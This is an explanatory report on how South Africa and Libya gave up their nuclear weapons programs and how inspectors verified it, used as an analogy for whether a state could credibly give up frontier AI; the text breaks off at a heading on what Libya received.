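# Nuclear disarmament by South Africa, Libya and Ukraine, and whether a state could give up frontier AI

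## What does giving up a weapon involve, and what is frontier AI capability made of?

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction or elimination of nuclear weapons. Most of it has come through treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, which cut both countries' arsenals but left them heavily armed. A few states have given up their entire arsenal or weapons program. South Africa secretly built a small arsenal and took it apart before letting international inspectors check the work. Libya announced in 2003 that it would surrender a weapons program that had not yet produced a bomb. Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and sent the warheads to Russia in return for compensation and promises about its security.

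Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build nearly all of them, and governments increasingly see them as a source of national power. If a state agreed, under pressure or for its own reasons, that it should not have this capability, could it give the capability up in a way that other states would believe? What might persuade it to do so, and what would diplomacy lose if it could not? The nuclear cases show how states have handled similar questions. "Disarmament" is only an analogy for AI, because a model is not itself a weapon, though people can use one to help make weapons or attack computer networks.

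### Rollback and its neighbours

Rollback means giving up weapons, or a weapons program, that a state already has. Restraint means deciding not to acquire them. Writers often treat the two as the same. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, once listed thirteen countries that had "eschewed or abandoned" nuclear weapon programs, including Japan and Australia as well as South Africa and Ukraine. Of the thirteen, only South Africa had built a bomb, and only Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited any. The others either stopped a program before building a bomb, which still counts as rollback, or never went ahead with a program. A state that has shown restraint needs to convince others that it has nothing, while a state that rolls back must also show how much it made, where all of it went, and why nobody should suspect that some is left.

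Ariel Levite's article *Never Say Never Again* adds a strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling them back, which Levite calls hedging. A hedging state stops short of a weapon but keeps the means to build one fairly quickly. From outside, hedging can look much like rollback, especially when the state keeps its enrichment plants and engineers.

A freeze and a cap are more modest steps than giving up a weapon. A freeze halts an activity, such as testing or making plutonium, and leaves existing weapons where they are. A cap sets a ceiling and permits everything below it. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998, a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York wanted Washington to encourage both governments to accept "visible, formal, and legally binding caps". The task force could recommend this without expecting either country to disarm.

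Proposals often combine these steps in sequence. In 2018 Siegfried Hecker, a metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues at Stanford proposed that North Korea should "halt, roll back and eliminate" its program over ten years, as Stanford News (2018) reported. According to China-US Focus, the halt would take the first year and the roll-back years two to five, with elimination after that. (Hecker's "roll back" is a middle stage, whereas rollback as defined above includes elimination.) The plan divided the program into eight categories, including plutonium, uranium enrichment, missile tests and personnel, and then into 22 facilities or activities. A state can therefore give up some parts of a nuclear capability and keep others.

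### The parts of a nuclear capability

*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) divides a nuclear weapons capability into fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the institutions and people behind the weapons. A somewhat more detailed list helps in judging what an outsider can check.

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion. Mined uranium contains less than 1 percent U-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and enrichment plants raise that share. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 percent, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. Making HEU takes large plants and a lot of time. Inspectors can weigh and sample it, and a state can make it unusable in weapons by diluting it. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia committed to turning 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into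 reactor fuel for sale to the United States.

Delivery vehicles, mainly missiles and aircraft, are big and expensive, so the Cold War treaties counted them instead of the warheads. But Mayhew and colleagues point out that almost all of these vehicles can also carry conventional explosives, and that few states would scrap their whole air force for the sake of nuclear disarmament.

Nuclear weapons are made in buildings that inspectors can visit, with machine tools that inspectors can watch a crew destroy. Finished warheads are also physical objects, but they are small, and states hide where they keep them. In the 1990s the United States and Russia tried to agree to exchange data about their stockpiles, but Russia ended the effort in 1995. Warheads proved harder to negotiate over than the material removed from them.

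A weapon design is information, recorded in drawings, calculations, test results and software. This makes inspection harder even when everyone means well, because inspectors must not learn how to build a bomb. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on a measuring system that would examine plutonium behind a barrier and give only yes-or-no answers on whether the item contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass passed an agreed threshold. They never settled how the host and the inspectors could both trust the same instrument.

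Operational control is the authority and the means to fire a weapon. It consists of a chain of command, trained crews, and the codes that unlock the weapon. Outsiders can see very little of it. A state can have warheads on its soil without having operational control of them, and Ukraine was largely in this position.

Inspectors can count a laboratory's staff and watch the laboratory close, but Mayhew and colleagues call it "virtually impossible to eliminate knowledge underlying a nuclear weapons programme". The science is old, and a determined government with money and time could work it out again. They argue that, in purely technical terms, nuclear disarmament is never irreversible. A disarming state can, however, make rebuilding unattractive. Specialists who discussed this in 2018 proposed judging disarmament by how much rebuilding would cost, how difficult it would be, how long it would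 take, and how likely others would be to notice. The same criteria apply to AI, and they make a fairer test than asking whether a capability has gone for ever.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to make or acquire them. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Because of the cutoff date, South Africa could not have joined as a nuclear-weapon state however many bombs it had, so it had to get rid of them to join.

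The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that the non-nuclear members keep their promise. Its inspections and accounts are called safeguards, which its 2022 glossary defines as the technical means by which the agency verifies what states have undertaken. For a non-nuclear member, safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. They aim to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The five nuclear-weapon states face far less scrutiny and choose which civilian sites to offer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported the agency's conclusion that, in these five states, nuclear material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards in the permitted way. That conclusion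 does not cover how many weapons the five hold.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Correctness is easier to check because the state has told the inspectors where to look. They can go there, weigh the material, and compare what went into a plant with what came out and what remains. To check completeness, they need evidence that nothing is hidden in places the state hasn't mentioned. For years the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. Then some states with full safeguards agreements, most famously Iraq, were found to have hidden nuclear work elsewhere, and in 1993 the agency set out to test completeness as well. This led in 1997 to a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even so, the agency says that it cannot offer absolute assurance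 and aims for "credible assurances".

No measurement of a large stock is perfect, so inspectors need to know how big a discrepancy should worry them. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For HEU the figure is 25 kilograms of U-235, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The HEU figure counts only U-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, roughly a litre and a half by volume, or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn HEU metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, while material in used reactor fuel would take one to three months.

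The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to plan inspections. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is a mistake to read it as the least material a bomb requires, as people often do (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it cannot afford, so the value has become a political matter among its members. Moore concedes that the higher threshold arguably leaves a hole, since a state might divert enough for a weapon and stay under it. The number still helps inspectors distinguish a discrepancy of a few grams, which is noise, from one of 30 kilograms, which is cause for alarm.

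### What a frontier AI capability consists of

A finished AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights come from training. A program starts with random weights and has the model predict each fragment of a text from the fragments before it. The program then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, using thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Further training makes the model better at following instructions, writing software or solving problems. Running the finished model is called inference. Chips load the weights and compute an answer to a question, without changing the file.

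Training a model and running it differ greatly in scale. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nvidia's H100, a chip that became the standard for AI work after 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 25 of these chips, and compression can lower that number. Serving millions of users takes many more. But a state that lost its training centres could still run the model if it kept the file and a few racks of chips.

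| Part | What it does | Object or information? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make up the model; whoever has the file and enough chips can run it | Information |
| Chips | Do the arithmetic for training and inference | Object |
| Training data and code | Supply the examples, and the software that learns from them | Information |
| Algorithms | The methods: how to arrange the model, prepare the data and get more out of each chip | Information, some of it public |
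| Skilled staff | Choose the methods, find faults and keep large training runs going | People, with some knowledge that exists in no file |
| Electricity | Runs and cools the chips | Physical supply, through visible lines and substations |

Chips and electricity are the parts of frontier AI capability that resemble uranium, since an inspector could in principle count the chips and meter the power. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. Like a warhead design, they are information, but a design is useless without fissile material and a factory, while weights need only chips, which a state may own for ordinary business. Weights can also be copied, unlike uranium, and a single stray copy is the whole model, so the idea of a significant quantity does not apply to them.

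### Where the comparison strains

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, find that nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, which matters for anyone hoping to control either technology. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. By their account, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building such models.

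They think the differences matter more. Nuclear technology, they argue, has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, while an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less clear than that. Some countries have reprocessed used fuel to make new reactor fuel, and IAEA rules allow the use of uranium in naval reactors, which is a military use that involves no bomb. The point about AI seems right, and it means that a state that gave up its best models would lose something its hospitals, laboratories and software firms may use every day, whereas South Africa lost a weapon when it dismantled its bombs.

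Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are also hard to move across a border without anyone noticing. By contrast, very little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer publishes its weights, making it an open-weight model. Klyman and Piliero note that a little extra training can cheaply remove such a model's safety limits. When they wrote, many models one generation behind the best were already free to download. A state could delete its most advanced model and replace it the same week with a slightly older one that anyone can download.

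A government that promised to give up frontier AI would mostly be promising on behalf of private firms, some of which have data centres in several countries and shareholders in many more. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. South Africa's bombs, by contrast, belonged to the state, and the officials who decided to dismantle them could give orders to the people who did the work.

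## How did South Africa show that it had dismantled its bombs?

South Africa took its nuclear bombs apart in secret, joined the NPT, and only then told the world that the bombs had existed. When the government invited IAEA inspectors to check, it had no bombs left to show them, so they had to use old records, leftover parts and a great deal of waste uranium to work out what South Africa had made and whether any of it was missing.

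South Africa's weapons program grew out of secret research on nuclear explosives for mining, which a minister allowed in 1971. In 1974 the prime minister turned the work towards a small nuclear deterrent. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), then under an earlier name, enriched the uranium at Pelindaba near Pretoria and finished a first device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, then took over and built the rest at the Circle, a plant hidden inside a vehicle-testing centre. All of them were gun-type devices, the simplest kind, in which propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) down a barrel into another so that the two together can explode. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, estimates that each device contained 50 to 60 kilograms of HEU.

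When the government decided to stop the programme in November 1989, South Africa had six complete devices, and Armscor had made the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA, counts only five of the six as weapons, because the first was fit only for an underground test (*A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, 2020).

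F. W. de Klerk, who had become president in 1989, ordered Armscor in writing on 26 February 1990 to dismantle everything, melt down the highly enriched uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The plant that made the uranium had shut at the start of that month. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the uranium on 6 September, and the country's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect ten days later. These dates come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

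### The first inventory

On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. The list included hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium and did not mention a weapons program. This broke no rule, because South Africa had done the weapons work before it joined the treaty. It had to declare the material it held but did not have to explain what the material had been for.

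Inspectors could guess that South Africa had made nuclear weapons. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA's team, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, that the country had more highly enriched uranium (HEU) than its research reactor would have needed. The IAEA's General Conference, where African governments were vocal, had already asked the agency to verify that South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete.

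Between December 1991 and August 1992, the team met AEC officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna. The AEC first offered only the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant, the source of the HEU. The team wanted more and received the accounts of a larger plant that made reactor fuel, figures for electricity use, a history of imports, and the AEC's yearly tallies of uranium it could not account for.

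The inspectors were lucky that the AEC still had many of its papers from the mid-1970s onwards, because safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years. Somebody could have forged the papers, so the inspectors gave samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which all found that the dates were right.

The team had free access but did not find the weapons program. At Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, the inspectors saw a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts told them that the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive at Vastrap. South Africa had in fact never tested one there, but it had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s, and Armscor had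 renovated one of them in 1988.

The agency also reported finding no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Olli Heinonen, who later ran the IAEA's safeguards department, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the 1992 report did not mention any sign of a weapons program. The two findings are consistent, because an inventory can list all the nuclear material a country holds without showing what the country once did with it.

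### Balancing the uranium

To find out whether South Africa had declared all of its HEU, the inspectors needed to know how much it had ever made. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, called feed, and splits it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, called tails. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, nor does it change one isotope into another, so two sums must hold over the life of the plant:

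- feed = product + tails
- U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the tails

If a state has hidden some HEU, the declared product and the tails together will contain less U-235 than went in.

The IAEA's reports on South Africa give no tonnages. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) provides an outside estimate. Cochran, who worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used percentages that South African officials had made public and their unpublished estimate of the tails, which he got from other sources. The table shows his balance for the pilot plant. The U-235 in the feed and tails is the mass multiplied by the percentage.

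| | Uranium (kg) | Share of U-235 | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In:** natural uranium feed | 337,047 | 0.711% | 2,396 |
| **Out:** tails | 333,644 | 0.456% | 1,521 |
| **Out:** HEU for weapons | 843 | 90% | 758 |
| **Out:** research reactor fuel | 80 | 45% | 36 |
| **Out:** power reactor fuel | 2,482 | 3.25% | 81 |

The four outputs add up to the feed in both columns, within a kilogram or two of rounding. That proves nothing by itself, because Cochran worked backwards from the tails, which forces the totals to match. The test is whether the 758 kilograms of U-235 in the weapons line matches the amount South Africa had in its vault.

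The main difficulty is the waste, or tails, which contained some 99 percent of the uranium and nearly two-thirds of the U-235, and which nobody had measured well. The AEC had weighed and analysed its HEU carefully because it was valuable, but it regarded depleted uranium as nearly worthless. It kept the tails in about 600 cylinders, filled in layers as the plant ran, while the U-235 content drifted between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. The average was 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. The plant had produced about 370 tonnes of tails (the table leaves out some 37 tonnes from start-up periods), so one standard deviation amounts to about 263 kilograms of U-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The AEC itself gave the margin at two standard deviations as 526 kilograms.

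Answering press reports, the AEC said that its 526-kilogram margin was more than five times the "actual discrepancy". Cochran inferred from this that the vault held 88 to 105 kilograms less U-235 than the calculation predicted, or about two bombs' worth. The AEC said the missing U-235 was in the tails. This is arithmetically plausible, since the gap would close if the tails averaged about 0.48 percent U-235 instead of 0.456. Cochran replied that a better measurement could just as easily lower the average and widen the gap.

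The IAEA's inspectors had run into the same problem in 1992, when their own calculations showed "apparent discrepancies" in U-235 at both enrichment plants. They thought poor accounting might be the cause. The AEC had never had a formal program for measuring its depleted uranium. Its managers had also been unwilling to stop production and drain the equipment for stocktaking, so they did not know exactly how much uranium was inside the plant.

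Four more visits followed. The team reviewed particular periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, asked AEC officials to explain what had happened, and was left with a much smaller discrepancy at the pilot plant. In 1993 the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the balance was consistent with the feed, allowing for the normal uncertainty of such data. It didn't publish the size of the discrepancy before or after the review.

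The team then tried a different check, estimating how much HEU the plant could have made from how many separating stages were running, for how long, and how well. According to Cochran's reconstruction, the plant produced HEU for only about 115 months of its fifteen years, and was otherwise unfinished, starting up, making reactor fuel, or shut after a chemical accident in August 1979. South Africa could have hidden production by falsely claiming a shutdown, so the inspectors went through thousands of records of the plant's operations and shutdowns, along with technical reports on the chemical losses peculiar to its process. One of them rebuilt fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator. He told PNNL's interviewers that he never doubted the papers, because after a while he could recognise the habits of individual record-keepers, and he didn't think anyone could fake those.

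The estimate of what the plant could have made agreed with South Africa's declaration. This strengthened the evidence because the estimate, unlike the first method, did not depend on the badly measured tails. But the two methods were not fully independent, because the AEC supplied the records for both. The electricity figures began only in 1980, two years after HEU production started. Some of the feed was natural uranium from foreign suppliers whose names South Africa wished to protect, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents.

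All of this works only because uranium, unlike the weights of an AI model, cannot be copied. If someone takes 50 kilograms out of the plant, the remaining stock is 50 kilograms short of the amount in the records, even if finding the gap takes years of work.

### Checking bombs that no longer existed

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to look at everything connected with them. The week before, officials acting on his orders had finished destroying nearly all the classified papers, including drawings, so the inspectors would have to rely on whatever evidence was left.

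Teams of about a dozen people made three main visits between April and August. Legally these were not inspections, since South Africa had no duty to show anyone its past work. Most of the inspectors had come from Iraq, where they were used to obstruction and lies. The South Africans had seen news footage of the IAEA blowing up Iraqi buildings and didn't want the same treatment. According to Kelley, the only IAEA staff member cleared to examine weapon designs, the tension lasted a day or two. His share of the work took about 30 days in the field, while reconciling the uranium took hundreds of days.

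The inspectors' most important task was to account for the weapons HEU. They compared Armscor's records of dismantling the HEU parts with the AEC's accounts, and audited the transfers between the two organisations over the life of the program. They concluded that all the HEU sent to Armscor had been returned and was under safeguards. This audit covered only HEU that appeared in the AEC's books, which is why the reconstruction of the plant's output was so important.

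Armscor had kept a log book for each completed weapon, listing its parts by number, and had saved some of the parts, whole or partly destroyed. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could make sense of Afrikaans then spent about four days in a vault checking the numbers on the parts against the log books and the lists of what Armscor had taken apart. The numbers matched, which tied the surviving parts to particular bombs. Such a match would be hard to fake for a weapon that had never existed.

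The inspectors also talked to the people who had run the program, and they visited its sites, including some that weren't on South Africa's list. At Vastrap they watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. The two sides had agreed that a shaft counted as useless once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one.

The records had gaps. Those for dismantling the hardware were short handwritten lists, and there were none for the demonstration device or the early experimental models. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal. South Africa had also set limits on the inspections in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, because the answers might have led to people and companies still in South Africa being prosecuted for breaking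 sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley says that these limits did not hinder the inspectors. The limits did mean that outsiders learned less about who had helped the program.

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that everything it had examined was consistent with the program South Africa had declared, and that it had found no sign of sensitive parts that were still usable. It had not yet explained the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant. The remaining work took much longer than the bomb inspections, as inspectors had to sample thousands of drums of waste uranium and contaminated filters that the AEC kept on a hillside. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the first inventory was verified as correct in 1995. Work on the last of the difficult waste continued until 2012. The IAEA first stated in 2010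 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, as it does for countries about which it has no open questions.

The African National Congress, which came to power in 1994, welcomed the disclosure but was suspicious of it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS). Some independent researchers still question whether South Africa disclosed all of its HEU production and any foreign help, according to South African History Online. The matter would be hard to reopen because the IAEA kept its detailed findings confidential and then lost them. Some of the files were found in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year.

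The evidence that South Africa dismantled its bombs is strong, because the HEU, the parts and the paperwork all support it. The evidence that it declared all its HEU is weaker, because it rests on a material balance with a wide margin of error and on the South Africans' openness. That openness deserves some weight, but a clever cheat would also try to appear cooperative. Kelley's first lesson from the case is that a disarming state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it.

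### What South Africa kept

South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from them. Cochran estimated that the country had HEU equivalent to 735 ± 53 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment, which he thought was enough for twelve bombs like its own. The AEC maintained that the country had barely enough for six, perhaps because some of the HEU was less enriched than the designers wanted. The government declined to publish the total because, it said, the stock was all in one place.

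South Africa has used some of this HEU to produce medical isotopes, under IAEA inspection. The AEC also planned to dilute part of the stock into reactor fuel from September 1992. The rest remains in South Africa. According to the South African news site BusinessTech, the Center for Public Integrity reported in March 2015 that the country still had enough for half a dozen bombs, locked in a former silver vault at Pelindaba, and had rebuffed repeated American demands to give it up. NTI still lists South Africa as a holder of civilian HEU under safeguards, without giving an amount. So a government that wanted a bomb again would already have the ingredient that is hardest to make, although inspectors would probably notice if it went missing.

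The state also kept its larger enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel, and began converting part of the pilot plant for research on laser enrichment. The machine tools from the Circle went to ordinary industry, and inspectors monitored them until 2004, when the IAEA decided that its money was better spent elsewhere.

Kelley thought the most worrying site was Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town where the first gun experiments had taken place, rather than the Circle. He believed Somchem still had the test facilities, computer codes and experienced staff to start a new program quickly. He also found that in 1993 staff at the Circle were making magnets of the size and strength used in uranium centrifuges. He suspects that this work may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose customers included Libya.

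### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

The most common explanation is that South Africa no longer needed the bombs. It had been fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union, but by 1989 there was a ceasefire. NTI attributes the decision to the departure of the Cuban troops, Namibia's independence and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The dissolution can't have prompted the decision, because it came almost two years after de Klerk's order, though the Soviet Union's decline was already plain when he gave it.

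The bombs had never mattered much to the war in Angola. A test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, and by Kelley's account Armscor did not finish a single usable weapon for about six years, while the fighting was going badly. In 1985, the government capped the arsenal at seven bombs. Its stated plan was to keep other countries unsure whether it had bombs, then to tell Washington privately to gain leverage, and finally to carry out a test if it had to. The plan was aimed at the United States at least as much as at any army in Angola. The end of the war therefore removed only a weak reason for keeping the bombs, and the armed forces did not object when they were dismantled.

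A less flattering explanation is that a white minority government did not want a black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. The timing fits, since de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela in the same month that he ordered the dismantling. But he left his successors several hundred kilograms of HEU, which he could have sold or sent abroad if his main aim had been to keep the bomb from them. Kelley gives a milder version, in which the government expected to lose power and wanted an outside body to confirm what it had done. This explains the invitation to the inspectors in 1993 better than it explains the order to dismantle the weapons in 1990.

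The remaining explanation is isolation. South Africa was under trade sanctions and an arms embargo, and the United States had stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor. NTI says that the government concluded it would gain more by giving up the weapons than by keeping them. This explanation has the best documentary support, since the IAEA records that de Klerk gave his order in preparation for joining the NPT, which South Africa could not do while it had bombs. It also helps explain why he kept the HEU, which the treaty allowed. This doesn't rule out the other motives, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from officials who ran the program. Kelley noticed that these officials described only political uses for the bombs and never a military one, which he thought was convenient after the fact.

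## What did Libya hand over, and what did it get in return?

Libya never built a nuclear bomb, but when it gave up its program in December 2003, it had crates of imported centrifuge parts, about two tonnes of uranium gas and a set of bomb drawings. Within three months nearly all of the sensitive equipment had left the country, most of it for the United States. In return, Libya got diplomatic relations with Washington and an end to sanctions. It got no promise of protection, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

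### What Libya had bought

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and later admitted that its nuclear program had aimed at weapons from the mid-1980s. It had little of the industry that South Africa could draw on, so it turned to foreign suppliers. It mainly wanted gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier U-238 drifts towards the wall and the U-235 collects nearer the middle. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers link many of them in a cascade, where each stage further enriches the output of the one before.

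A foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 but never produced a working one. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in 1984, but Libyan officials thought it too demanding. They bought some from him around 1990, but much of the equipment sat in Dubai because of a UN embargo. Libya tried again in 1995, and two years later Khan's network delivered 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges, an old type, and components for 200 more. Libyan engineers began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines in late 2000. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* says they finished the smallest, but the IAEA's final report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), says that none was complete when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002.

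Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, the L-2. Two samples came in 2000, and parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002. The rotors, the parts that spin, never came. Inspectors who looked at the L-2 parts in January 2004 found them still in their boxes.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into the machines. It owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, but the conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company could not make hexafluoride. Khan's network supplied about two tonnes of the gas, after initial discussions of twenty. Two tonnes made from natural uranium contain less than 10 kilograms of U-235, and the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so NTI's estimate that the gas could have yielded one weapon looks generous. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, judged that Libya was several years from a bomb.

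### The secret talks and the BBC China

The sanctions on Libya began over terrorism, not weapons. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an arms and air travel embargo because Libya had not cooperated with investigations into the bombing of two airliners, one over Lockerbie in Scotland and one over Niger. The embargo ended in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion. The United States kept its own, older sanctions. In earlier contacts, American officials had told Libya that its weapons and its support for terrorism remained issues besides Lockerbie, according to Hart and Kile's chapter *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* in the 2005 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

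In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence reportedly told Britain's MI6 that Libya was willing to give up its weapons programs. The CIA joined the talks, which stayed secret for nine months. Libya kept buying centrifuge parts during the talks. In October the United States and its partners intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound from Dubai for Tripoli, and seized centrifuge parts from it at the Italian port of Taranto. They missed one container, which reached Libya the following March. Libya reported it to the IAEA and let it be taken away.

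CIA and MI6 teams visited Libya in October and December 2003, saw dozens of sites and interviewed scientists, whose openness reportedly struck them. British and Libyan officials drafted a statement in London on 16 December, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Gaddafi to help settle it. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors at once. It also agreed to sign the IAEA's additional protocol, a type of agreement introduced in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access.

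### Moving it to Tennessee

The bomb drawings left Libya first, on 22 January 2004, under IAEA seal. On 26 January, American transport planes carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from the nuclear and missile programs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The cargo included containers of uranium hexafluoride and the two complete L-2 centrifuges. The parts of the conversion plant also went to the United States that month.

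Most of the rest had been shipped out by March, including five Scud-C missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the March shipment at over 1,000 tons, while NTI says over 1,000 parts. Russia took back between 13 and 17 kilograms (accounts differ) of fuel enriched to 80 percent, which it had supplied for Libya's research reactor. The ore concentrate stayed in Libya.

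The United States and the IAEA disagreed about who should do what. After reportedly difficult negotiations, they agreed that the Americans and British would remove the equipment, while the IAEA would seal some items and keep the right to examine all of them later. Hart and Kile think the agency's part was valuable because a multilateral body could confirm Libya's account, whereas for the missiles other governments had to rely on what Libya, Britain and the United States told them.

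### Why this was easier to check than South Africa

Inspectors in Libya could examine the equipment itself, whereas those in South Africa arrived after the country had dismantled its bombs and had to rely on records. Moving Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee also meant that inspectors didn't have to keep checking whether Libya was using them again.

The biggest difference from South Africa was that Libya said it had never enriched any uranium. If that was true, inspectors would not have to balance product against feed and waste, a calculation that took years at Pelindaba. To test the claim, they wiped surfaces and checked the samples for uranium particles. They found particles of enriched uranium, including HEU, on the centrifuges, which might have meant that Libya was lying. Libya said the equipment had arrived contaminated. In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the IAEA for comparison,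 and after analysing them the agency accepted Libya's explanation.

The IAEA also gathered evidence from Libya's suppliers. It interviewed members of Khan's network, talked to manufacturers, and examined shipping and payment records, most of which Libya could not have falsified. South Africa, by contrast, had put its foreign suppliers off limits, and its own enrichment organisation had provided nearly all the records that inspectors used to check it.

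None of this could show that Libya had declared everything. The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when the available information supported it, and "not inconsistent" when there was too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It judged Libya's account of the L-2 order "consistent", but its account of the early centrifuge work and its statements about the program as a whole only "not inconsistent". The Libyans had little paperwork from the 1980s and blamed this on repeated reorganisations.

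Some caution was justified because Libya's first account, four pages long, left out the country's dealings with Khan before 1995. The agency learned of them only in 2007, from people in his network. The account also omitted two boxes of microfiche with plans for nuclear plants, one of them designed to separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The numbering suggested that there had been more boxes, but Libya said there were none. Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reported that the omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. They still show that a cooperative government can give an incomplete declaration, and that outsiders were needed to correct this one.

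The inspectors could do even less about information. Libya said it had never received the bomb drawings in electronic form, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) called it "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements. In September 2008 the agency ended its special investigation and moved to routine inspections, although it had not yet concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material.

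### What Libya received

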